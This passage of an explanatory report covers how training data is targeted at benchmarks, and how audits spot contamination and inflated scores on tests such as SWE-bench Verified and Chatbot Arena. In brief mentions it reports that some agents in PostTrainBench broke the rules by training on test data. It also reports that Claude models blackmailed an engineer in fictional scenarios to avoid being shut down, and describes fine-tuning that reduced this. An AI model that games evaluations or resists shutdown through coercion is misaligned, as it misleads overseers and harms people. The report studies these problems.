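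In the main experiment, the data changed five times, as happens when a developer adds or revises sources, and ended up in 64 groups. The researchers kept the old proportions within most of the unchanged groups and recalculated the rest. This improved the average bits per byte by 12.0% over using each group in proportion to its size, and the model needed about 20,000 steps to match the result the comparison model reached after 61,000. Recalculating everything after each change improved the result by 12.2% but took 832 small training runs instead of 272.

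The same 52 tests were used to choose the mixture and to measure the result, so the 12% doesn't show how much the model improved at anything else. A mixture chosen this way will favor text that raises scores on those tests. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the chosen web text leaned towards science, mathematics, technology and software development. The choice between good methods may matter less than the choice of tests. *FastMix* (2026) reports similar averages on 14 benchmarks for its own mixture (48.2) and for two earlier methods (47.5 and 47.2).

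### How BETR ranks documents

A mixture treats all documents on a topic alike, although one chemistry page may explain reaction rates and another may advertise laboratory gloves. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, presents benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), which scores individual documents in three steps.

1. **Embed.** An embedding model turns 10 million sampled documents and thousands of benchmark questions with their answers into lists of numbers. The questions come from the benchmarks' training sets, not their test sets.
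2. **Score.** Each question ranks all the sampled documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank that any question gives it, so a page that closely matches one chemistry question scores well even if it is useless for every other question.
3. **Predict.** A simple, fast classifier learns to tell the top 10% of the sample from the rest. It then scores the whole collection, and the program keeps the best-scoring text, by default a tenth of all tokens.

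There were more than 14,000 questions, and a document in the top 10% was typically among the 200 closest to at least one of them. Even these documents were only moderately similar to the questions.

Precise targets worked better than broad ones. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 62.2% on the ten tests when every question was a separate target, 59.5% when the program merged each benchmark's questions into one average target, and 58.3% when all the benchmarks shared a single target. Training on unfiltered text gave 56.0%.

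### Compute savings and the share of text to keep

The researchers trained more than 500 models with between 50 million and 6.6 billion parameters. For each selection of data, they used 53 combinations of model size and amount of text. They then fitted curves relating accuracy to compute, and compared how much compute each selection needed to reach the same accuracy.

The strongest competing method was DCLM-Baseline, a classifier that selects text resembling answers to instructions or simple explanations from a Reddit forum. BETR matched its performance with 2.1 times less compute (1.8 times less on DCLM-RefinedWeb and 2.5 times less on Nemotron-CC, a collection that includes text rephrased by language models). On each collection, BETR outperformed the other methods on nine of the ten tests.

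The benefit varied between abilities. Compared with unfiltered text from Nemotron-CC, BETR reduced the computing needed by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun or missing word refers to. The BETR study suggests that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. If so, choosing documents may raise a low score in science more easily than a low score in language understanding.

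Larger models needed less filtering. On Nemotron-CC, the best share of text to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations of training to a predicted 30% at 10²³. A small model is trained on little text and does best with the most relevant part, while a large model can also learn from more varied text. The 30% is an extrapolation, because the models used to fit the curves were trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations. The best share also depends on the collection, and for DCLM-RefinedWeb the prediction at 10²³ operations was only 10%.

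The formulas' results differ even more for larger models. Extending the formulas until the best share reaches 100% puts the point where filtering stops helping at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations on Nemotron-CC and about 10³⁰ on DCLM-RefinedWeb. Neither figure is a useful forecast, and the researchers warn that the formula may fail at extreme scales. A developer would have to measure the best share for each collection.

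### What targeting the reported tests costs

BETR can also target one benchmark at a time. The table shows scores in percent for 7-billion-parameter models trained on 140 billion tokens from DCLM-RefinedWeb. HellaSwag tests choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, MMLU tests academic subjects, TriviaQA tests general knowledge, and LAMBADA tests predicting the last word of a passage.

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | Average of ten tests |
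|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unfiltered) | 56.1 | 27.4 | 33.7 | 71.2 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 68.2 | 54.1 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 58.7 |
| All ten benchmarks | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 74.0 | 62.3 |

Choosing text to target one test improves the score on that test but can sharply lower scores on others. Text chosen for HellaSwag more than halved the TriviaQA score, and text chosen for MMLU lowered the LAMBADA score by 12 points. Targeting all ten tests together improved every score.

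Whether it also improves abilities that the ten tests miss is a separate question. Evaluation-aware targeting chooses text to resemble the benchmarks that the developer will report. Evaluation-blind targeting chooses text to resemble other benchmarks only. The BETR study compared them by aiming one selection at the ten standard benchmarks and another at 39 different ones, such as law school admission questions, reading comprehension and logic puzzles. The researchers then trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens of each selection. The scores are averages in percent, with DCLM-RefinedWeb first and Nemotron-CC second:

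| Selection | Ten standard tests | 39 other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 63.3 / 64.9 | 44.2 / 45.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 64.8 / 65.9 | 46.3 / 50.4 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0 / 66.6 | 46.4 / 50.6 |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5 / 67.5 | 44.2 / 48.5 |

For a developer who reports the ten standard tests, the last row of the table is evaluation-aware and the row above it is evaluation-blind. Compared with DCLM-Baseline, evaluation-aware targeting scored 1.7 and 1.6 points higher on the ten tests in the two collections, but 2.1 and 1.9 points lower on the other 39. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, it was no better on the 39 than unfiltered text. A developer who looked only at the reported tests would have chosen the model with the narrower abilities. On both collections, the largest loss was in symbolic problems, such as logic and arithmetic.

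DCLM-Baseline may have had an advantage on the 39 tests. The tests come from the test suite of the project that built it, and its designers chose its examples of good text by checking candidates against benchmarks. This could explain part of the two-point loss. Against unfiltered text, which nobody tuned in this way, the evaluation-aware model lost nothing on the 39 tests overall and gained 3.5 points on Nemotron-CC.

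Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) independently found a similar effect with a much cruder method. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, they ranked documents only by how well their word frequencies matched those of seven tests, then trained models with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens, with three runs for each selection. Accuracy on the seven tests rose each time they kept a smaller, better-matched share of the DCLM text, while average accuracy on four other tests fluctuated around the level for unfiltered text. Matching a test's vocabulary is therefore enough to raise scores on it, which makes it harder to know how much of BETR's larger gain reflects a better grasp of the subject.

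### Whether varied targets produce general ability

The best evidence that they do is the evaluation-blind model's performance on the ten tests it did not target. On both collections, it scored 1.7 points higher than a model trained on unfiltered text. It led DCLM-Baseline by 0.7 points on one collection and 0.2 on the other. The 0.2-point lead could easily be chance, since ten repeated training runs at a smaller scale had a standard deviation of 0.24 points.

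The researchers also varied the number of targets, adding the 39 benchmarks gradually in two random orders. Scores on the ten unseen tests did not improve between one target and five, but rose steadily after that. Adding benchmarks probably also added example questions, so some of this rise may come from more examples rather than greater variety.

Another comparison suggests that variety matters less. The researchers aimed BETR at several kinds of text instead of benchmarks. Targeting computer-generated mathematics exercises, a very narrow kind of text, raised the average on the ten tests from 56.0% to 60.4%, while targeting all 39 benchmarks together raised it to 60.9%. Targeting code from GitHub lowered it to 52.3%. The exercises are questions with short answers, so perhaps much of the benefit comes from choosing text that explains or answers something, whatever the subject.

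Even with 39 targets, the evaluation-blind selection did worse than unfiltered text on PIQA and HellaSwag. On PIQA, a test of how to do everyday physical tasks, it needed at least twice as much computing to reach the same score. A developer who uses varied benchmarks as targets therefore still needs to test the model separately on benchmarks unlike the targets.

*DAiSy* (2026) selects text during training and compares a target made of benchmark questions with one made of web pages that a quality filter rated highly. The web-page target also improved benchmark results, although it included no benchmark questions. With the benchmark target, the share of science and academic text rose from 16% to 37% as the selection became stricter. Choosing documents by similarity alone made the model much worse at predicting general web text.

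Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a small trial with a partly trained model of 32 billion parameters. The researchers continued its training on text that had earlier pushed it either towards copying patterns or towards applying a general rule. The model moved in the intended direction in both cases, while randomly chosen text left it switching between the two. The trial used only one test, so it provides little evidence of how broadly the result holds.

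The BETR study suggests that combining varied targets with lighter filtering could avoid the trade-off between specialized and general ability in large models, but it does not test this. All its experiments use English text, and nearly all the tests require short answers. It also does not check whether the differences remain after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They might shrink, as STAT's lead on MATH did after reinforcement learning.

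## What developers and data suppliers report doing

Most of the experiments so far trained small models and changed little besides the data. Developers change much more at once when they prepare a model for release, but their reports can still show whether they choose data based on the model's measured abilities, and what they do when that data doesn't work.

Most accounts detailed enough to check come from teams that publish their models. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) note in *Tülu 3* that in November 2024 none of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena had publicly available post-training data.

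### Tülu 3: one set of tests to guide, another to check

The Allen Institute for AI made the Tülu 3 family of models by further training Meta's Llama 3.1. The team listed the abilities it wanted, such as mathematics, programming and following precise instructions, and chose development tests for each. It then collected or generated training data for those abilities and used the development scores to adjust the mix. For every ability except safety, it set aside other tests and did not look at their scores during development.

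For instruction following, the team built its data around the development test, IFEval, which checks 25 kinds of requirement, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The team used GPT-4o to generate 29,980 instructions and answers covering all 25, each from the viewpoint of a different invented person to add variety. It used the same "persona" method for some of the mathematics and programming data. The unseen test, IFEval-OOD, has 52 other requirements, such as ending every sentence with an emoji.

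To see what each kind of data contributed, Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model several times and left out one kind each time. The scores are in percent:

| Fine-tuning data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD (unseen) | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| Without mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |

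The persona data added 19.2 points on IFEval and nothing on IFEval-OOD. The model had learned to meet IFEval's 25 kinds of requirement but was no better at meeting new ones. The mathematics data added 8 points on the development test and 9 on the unseen one. The team aimed both kinds of data at tests it knew, so aiming at a test doesn't determine whether the gain carries over to a new one. Leaving data out makes the training set smaller, so these runs don't compare targeted data with an equal amount of other data.

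Gains from later training carried over better to IFEval-OOD. Training the model on pairs of better and worse answers and with reinforcement learning raised its IFEval score by another 9.6 points and its IFEval-OOD score by 6.7.

The finished models did better on the tests that had guided their development than on unseen tests. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 averaged 76.2 on the development tests, compared with 74.1 for Meta's own version of the model, but 47.2 on the unseen tests, compared with 51.3. About half of its lead on the development tests came from safety, for which there was no unseen test. In mathematics, it led by 6.6 points on MATH and trailed by 12.6 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues suspect that the training data had taught their models to write everything in LaTeX, a typesetting language that MATH often requires and the other test does not. This interfered with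 the models' reasoning and with the program that reads their answers. The comparison may favor Meta's model, since nobody outside Meta knows whether the unseen tests guided that model's development.

### Olmo 3: trial runs for each kind of data

A year later, the same institute tested data for particular abilities before adding it to the mid-training of its next models. In a typical trial described in *Olmo 3*, the team trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens of candidate data and 5 billion of web text, and compared it with a copy trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. For mathematics, the team considered 25 sources in 80 trial runs and chose five. It then added promising sources to a full mix of 100 billion tokens, which it revised in five major rounds.

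The average mathematics score rose from 47.4 to 57.1 between the first mix and the fifth, and the average programming score rose from 23.4 to 27.7. The score for filling in missing code fell from 31.9 to 29.4 between the third round and the fifth, although *Olmo 3* describes the improvement as consistent across all measures.

A comparison with web text can show that a source is good for mathematics, but not that a map of weaknesses is a good way to choose sources. The team had also decided beforehand to prioritize mathematics and programming. Some of the reported gains lack even a comparison with web text. For one source, the team generated 100 variations on each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, and the MATH score rose by 13.2 points. That gain is relative to the model before the trial, so it includes whatever further training on web text would have added.

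The trials were more informative about side effects. Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised the score on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, from 55.6% to 58.8% but lowered a mathematics score from 6.1% to 4.5%. Data that demonstrates reasoning did the reverse, raising GSM8K from 18.4% to 26.8% and lowering MMLU from 55.2% to 53.7%. The team then tested the same trade-off with full mixes:

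| Mix | Mathematics | Programming | Open questions | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mathematics, code or reasoning data | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| No question-answering or instruction data | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 | 69.6 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 | 77.4 |

The second mix scored 3.5 points higher than the final mix in mathematics and 7.2 points lower on open questions. The first mix scored almost 30 points lower than the final mix in mathematics and no higher on open questions, so extra data for open questions had stopped helping. Developers can use measurements like these to fill in the table of gains they need to value a data purchase.

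*Olmo 3* also reports some failures. Four of the five kinds of synthetic text in a public collection did worse than natural text, so the team left them out. The web topic proportions it had optimized for pretraining brought no improvement in mid-training, so the team went back to the natural proportions. A mixture that suits one stage of training may therefore need retesting at the next.

For work with long documents, the Olmo 3 team used one set of tests during development and kept another unseen until the end. At a length of about 8,000 tokens, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 matched Qwen 2.5 32B on the development test (94.6% to 94.5%) but scored lower on the unseen one (52.1% to 57.6%). Both models were close to the maximum on the development test, so it could hardly have shown a difference between them. At about 65,000 tokens, where scores were lower, the two models were within 1.5 points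 of each other on both tests.

### Matching the data to the cause of a failure

*Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Actava AI further trained Kimi-K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, for healthcare. The team starts from the model's failed answers, whereas the Tülu and Olmo teams started from abilities they wanted. An AI agent runs the tests, reads the failures and writes new training data, while a person approves each plan and decides whether to keep the result.

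The agent chooses the kind of data based on why the model failed. If the model lacks a medical fact, the agent writes questions based on retrieved documents. If a reasoning step is wrong, the agent gets a corrected explanation from a leading model and writes new cases that need the same step. If the model leaves out required points or sends a badly formed command, the agent writes examples of the right behavior. It can also add examples of tasks the model already handles, to prevent forgetting.

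Unusually, the researchers list the rounds that failed. These are the results on MedXpertQA, a test of expert medical reasoning with 4,450 questions:

| Round | Change to the data | Score (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 56.9 | – |
| 1 | Corrected reasoning | 54.1 | Undo |
| 2 | More corrected reasoning | 54.5 | Undo |
| 3 | Medical knowledge, and tasks already mastered | 60.3 | Keep |
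| 4 | Better balance of mastered tasks | 63.6 | Keep |
| 5 | A capped version of the mix | 44.0 | Undo |
| Released model | Data from the work on all the tests | 65.5 | Release |

Data aimed at a diagnosed weakness twice made the model worse, which a report of only the first and last scores would have hidden. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had lacked facts as well as reasoning. This is plausible, but the third round also added the tasks the model had already mastered, and those alone might have prevented the earlier losses. In the fifth round, the model often failed to stop writing, so its low score is weak evidence of how much medicine it knew.

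The first round raised the average score on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to clinicians against criteria written by doctors, from 50.3% to 60.1%. But the team undid it because scores on a "degraded subset" had fallen by 25.2 points. Almost any retraining would produce such a subset if it consists of the questions whose scores fell, but a drop that large is still a good reason to look for damage that doesn't show in the average. The next round used cleaner data and shorter training, and reached 63.4%.

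MedAgentBench tests whether a model can use electronic patient records. Kimi-K2.6 often chose the right clinical action but left a required field out of the command or entered a wrong code. One round of practice with such commands raised its score from 84.7% to 94.3%, a large early gain that had little to do with medicine. A later rise, from 96.7% to 97.3%, came from fixing a fault in the test setup. The released model, which also had to do well on the other tests, scored 94.0%, compared with 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, a difference of one task out of 300.

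No test questions went into the training data, but the team wrote data to match failures on these benchmarks, used the scores to choose which rounds to keep, and reported results on the same benchmarks. This is evaluation-aware targeting, so the gains may be smaller on other medical tests. Scores on mathematics, science and general agent tasks held steady, which is good evidence against broad forgetting but doesn't show wider medical ability.

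Li and colleagues at Baidu looked for operations that their model could not combine. Using labels on 9,304 mathematics questions, they found that it correctly answered 74.5% of those that needed only arithmetic, but 27.5% of those that also required matching concepts, setting up equations, manipulating symbols and linking several steps. Questions of the second kind are harder for any model, so the gap alone doesn't prove an unusual weakness. The team then switched to training examples with the weak combinations, and the model's score on AIME rose. Because the training settings and the amount of instruction data stayed the same, this gain is more informative than a simple comparison before and after training.

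The newest account, *Micius-Flash* (2026), describes a 27-billion-parameter model for semiconductor engineering. Its developers built a knowledge tree from technical standards and reference works, and linked their synthetic examples to its nodes. When the model fails a test question, they trace the failure to a node and look for the cause. If the training data covers a topic too thinly, they divide the node further and retrieve more material. If the model struggles to combine topics, they generate more examples that combine them, and if the question itself is faulty, they correct it. Unlike EvalTree's trees, this tree doesn't come from a benchmark, so it can include topics that no test question covers.

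The team also built its own practice environments for agents. It collected more than 500 work scenarios, had experts check that they were realistic, and supplied the files, databases and software each one needed.

*Micius-Flash* averaged 64.2% on 12 tests of hardware programming, 15.0 points above a general model of the same size, and led it by 17.2 points on an agent test that its developers wrote. It is unclear how much the tree contributed to these gains, because the developers also trained four specialist models and combined their abilities in the final one. Some of the smaller gains may also be due to chance. On four subject tests, the model gained 1.85, 2.27, 8.00 and 6.56 points, which would fit one more correct answer out of 54, one out of 44, two out of 25 and four out of 61.

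### Selling both the diagnosis and the repair

Some companies sell this work as a service. Scale AI's *Advancing Frontier Model Evaluation* (2025) describes Scale Evaluation, a product that breaks down a model's results by language, topic and type of task. People grade the answers and explain what is wrong with the bad ones, and a program groups similar explanations into "error modes". For instance, complaints that a model ignored a request to write for people learning English might be grouped under "Failure to follow prose style instructions".

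This map sorts reasons for failure, which is closer to what a developer needs than a map of question topics. But the developer also needs to know how many requests could have led to each kind of failure, because 200 complaints about style could come from 400 requests that specified a style or from 20,000.

Scale AI says that it helps customers fix the problems, "whether that means retraining on targeted data or delaying a release". Its evidence that leading developers use the service is a quotation from an unnamed research lead at "a top-five frontier AI lab". The lab began with more than 10,000 human-graded test cases a week in several languages, then doubled the number and added languages. The quotation shows that the lab valued the diagnosis enough to buy more of it. But it contains nothing about what training data the lab then used or whether any score improved, and sellers tend to quote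 satisfied customers.

Scale also sells the data. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, listed both Scale Evaluation and a data service among Scale's products in October 2025. In September 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that Scale was also starting a public ranking of models by region, profession and age group, based on votes from people in more than 100 countries. Gupta and colleagues' CRAFT method also comes from Scale.

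A company that earns money from data benefits from finding gaps in a model's capabilities, especially gaps that more data seems likely to fix. This could affect which causes it looks for, though its diagnoses may still be right. Fixing Baidu's missing stop signal and the fault in Actava's test setup required no new data. Developers also have incentives, since high scores help them attract users and investors, but a developer that fixes a fault in its code saves the cost of new data.

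A customer can test whether a supplier's diagnosis of a model's weaknesses helps in choosing training data. If the supplier finds that a model is weak at drafting contracts in Portuguese and offers 2,000 examples, the customer could instead order 1,000 on that topic and 1,000 on random legal topics from the same writers. The customer would then train one copy of the model on each set and have someone other than the supplier write the final test. If both copies improve equally at drafting Portuguese contracts, the data was useful, but choosing its topic based on the diagnosis made no difference.

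## Audits of tests that training has aimed at

A customer who has an outsider write the final test can find out whether a model improved, but can't tell why from one score. If a model's chemistry score rises by 12 points after its developer buys chemistry data, the model may have learned a lot of chemistry, or it may mostly have learned how to take that test. An audit tries to find out which by testing the model in ways that its training did not target.

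### Four explanations for a higher score

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It lets a model recall an answer without working it out. Some agents in PostTrainBench broke the rules by training on test data, but contamination can also happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where many benchmarks and their solutions are posted.

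Practice with a test's format teaches a model to present its answers in the form the grader accepts. A model that learns to end its answer with an option letter can gain many points on a medical test without knowing any more medicine.

In narrow learning, the model does learn something, but the improvement doesn't extend to the rest of the ability that the test is supposed to represent. For example, the persona data for Tülu 3 raised the score on IFEval but not on IFEval-OOD. Broad learning improves the ability itself, so scores also rise on tests that look quite different.

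To tell these apart, an auditor needs several tests, each one step further from the original. Here are invented gains for a chemistry model, measured against a copy that trained on the same amount of untargeted data:

| Test | Gain in points | What the drop from the row above suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 12 | – |
| New questions on the same topics, in the same format | 10 | 2 points came from contamination |
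| The new questions in another format | 6 | 4 points came from practice with the format |
| Other tests of chemistry | 2 | 4 points came from narrow learning |

The last 2 points come from broad learning. The subtraction works only if the tests are about equally difficult, and small differences can be due to chance. If each test has 1,000 questions and the two models get different results on a fifth of them, the difference between the gains on two tests has a standard error of about 2 points. The audit would then be good evidence that the model had learned less than the original test suggests, but poor evidence of contamination.

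### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. People usually quote Goodhart's law in a shorter form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, applies the law to both benchmarks and the rewards that guide a model's training.

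Ulurmak and Kurban use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four mechanisms, all of which can affect a benchmark. In the regressional kind, a developer who selects the highest score also selects for good luck, as in the winner's curse. In the extremal kind, a link between score and ability that holds for ordinary models fails for an unusual one, such as a model trained on a million questions like those in the test. In the causal kind, a developer changes something, such as the answer format, that raises the score but not the ability. In the adversarial kind, someone exploits the measure for their own purposes. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that one cannot tell from a suspicious score which mechanism produced it.

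Goodhart's law implies that a test becomes a worse measure once developers target it, but a model's gain on that test can still be real. Suppose that models P and Q score 60% and 63% on a chemistry test, and that these scores are fair. P's developer then targets the test, and P's score rises to 72%. If 5 of the 12 points come from better chemistry and 7 from learning the test's format, P has overtaken Q, but by 2 points instead of 9. If only 1 point comes from better chemistry, Q is still better at chemistry even though the test ranks P higher. Someone who sees only the final scores can't tell these cases apart.

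### New questions and equal practice

An early audit tested whether models had memorized GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues produced GSM1k, a set of more than a thousand new problems of similar style and difficulty. A model that had memorized GSM8K, rather than learned to solve such problems, should do worse on the new set. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) reports that the gap between the two scores reached 8% for some models. The strongest models showed little sign of a gap.

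This design can detect contamination but not practice with the format. A model that has trained on 100,000 school problems has an advantage on both GSM8K and GSM1k, so comparing its two scores doesn't reveal that advantage.

*Training on the Test Task* (2024), by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, corrects for the advantage some models gain from more training on the task being tested. The researchers fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them. Suppose an older model scores 40% and a newer one 55%. If they score 56% and 58% after this fine-tuning, most of the newer model's lead came from having had more training on the task. The researchers found that differences in such training could explain why one family of models seemed better than another. They don't regard such training as cheating, since it need not involve any test questions.

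Equal practice also has drawbacks. An auditor can't fine-tune a model without access to it, which rules out many commercial models. The extra training evens out differences in narrow skills as well as in familiarity with the test format. If the newer model's developer had taught it methods for solving school problems, and the practice data taught the older model the same methods, the newer model's lead would shrink even though it was real.

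Auditors can also keep the problems and change the form of the answer. Sharma and Chopra gave five models 80 programming problems to solve in ordinary languages and in five obscure ones, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. The best result in the obscure languages was nine of the 80 problems, or 11.2%. Giving the models three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

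The collapse shows that skill in Python carries over poorly to Brainfuck, but not that the Python scores are inflated. Sharma and Chopra attribute it to unfamiliarity, but the inventors of these languages made them hard to use on purpose, and even an excellent Python programmer would struggle with them. To test whether a score depends on practice with a format, an auditor has to change the format without making the task much harder.

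### Training data from Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own requests, so nobody can memorize the whole test in advance, but the site also gives developers requests to train on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from 42 developers. A developer that runs its own model receives every request the site sends to that model, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers may get only a fifth of the data. The paper estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely available weights received 29.7% between them.

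Old requests are useful because some of them come up again. In a sample of requests that the site sent to the AI company Cohere, 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Counting requests with nearly the same meaning raised the figure to 9%.

To find out how much such data helps, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times with the same settings and changed only the share of Arena data. They then used ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the site, and had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Figures are in percent:

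| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate, raising it by 26.4 points. Test requests that also appeared in the training data could explain only part of this rise. Even if a fifth of the test requests had been in the training data and the model had won every one of those comparisons, that would have added only about 15 points.

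The MMLU scores are too weak a test to support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the gains don't carry over more broadly. Better answers to open requests would probably not raise a score on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, even if users everywhere preferred them. A fairer test of broad learning would use open requests from people who don't visit the Arena, such as a company's customers, and have people judge the answers. The experiment does show that access to the data can change a model's apparent rank, which matters when some developers receive far more of it than others.

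The researchers also found that some developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure the benefit, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap was due to chance, but a developer could still have gained four places by publishing only the higher score.

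The benefit of testing many versions is less clear, because the study gives two incompatible figures for its simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20. As the researchers acknowledge, many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the site.

### SWE-bench Verified: leaked answers and faulty tests

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real software bug. The model writes a fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI produced the benchmark in 2024 by having experts review 1,699 problems from an older one and keeping 500. AI developers then used it widely to announce progress. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised others to stop too.

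OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned. One, for example, rejected correct repairs unless they included a function named "get_annotation". Other tests checked for repairs that the description left out.

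The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved only the other 418 would score 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

Contamination can raise scores more when tests are faulty. If a test requires an arbitrary name that the description omits, a capable programmer can't guess it, but a model that has seen the original repair may remember it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote that the parameter had probably been added in version 4.1 or 4.2 of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months. Some of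 the 31 solutions may have been lucky guesses, so 6.2 points is the most that recall could have added on these problems.

OpenAI then checked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for leaked answers. For each problem, GPT-5 had 15 turns to get details out of them. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or repairs. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one problem's description and repair from its identification number alone. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for that.

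These recitations are convincing evidence of contamination, but they don't measure its effect on scores. OpenAI says that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but doesn't give the number of leaked problems or the success rates with and without a leak. A model might also have solved a leaked problem without having seen it. The faulty tests are a stronger reason to drop the benchmark, because they would limit its use even for a model that had never seen it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, also rates the benchmark "Flawed" in its review, *SWE-bench Verified*.

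OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same probing found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. SWE-bench Pro also includes publicly available problems, so this advantage may not last.

### High benchmark scores and real work

A developer could avoid contamination entirely and still improve its model mainly on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI looks for this by giving models tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The six included the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In an earlier round in October, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% on Epoch's rubric (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

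Training aimed at benchmarks is one possible reason why models do better on benchmarks than at real work. Hong and colleagues compare it to teaching a student for a college entrance exam. They also give two reasons that don't involve such training. Benchmark designers often aim to measure progress over earlier AI rather than compare AI with people, and they favor tasks that are easy to grade.

A test of this kind can compare models only roughly. The October round used 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If the gap between two models typically varies by 20 points from task to task, the average gap over 11 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points. If one model scored 17 points higher than another, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 29 points.

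Models with similar overall scores may also be good at different things. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 led the October round with 166 and 164 on the overall index, but Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on software engineering, 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, but also found it weak at software engineering.

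Epoch's result shows that a model can lead the index without doing Epoch's work to the expected standard. It is not evidence that any developer trained its model for benchmarks. To check for that, an auditor would have to compare each model's scores on established benchmarks with its scores on new benchmarks that test the same skills.

### Training on cases like the test

The clearest separation of narrow from broad learning comes from tests of behavior. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data to reduce this. The last column gives the average rate of misbehavior on three such tests:

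| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with better ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More scenarios and answers of this kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows have almost the same score, even though the advice data looks quite unlike the tests. In that data, a person faces the dilemma and the AI only talks to them, while in the scenarios the AI itself faces the temptation and acts.

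The researchers then ran a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of bad behavior. Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehavior on this audit, and the model trained on advice did best. A developer who looked only at the original tests would have thought the two models equally safe.

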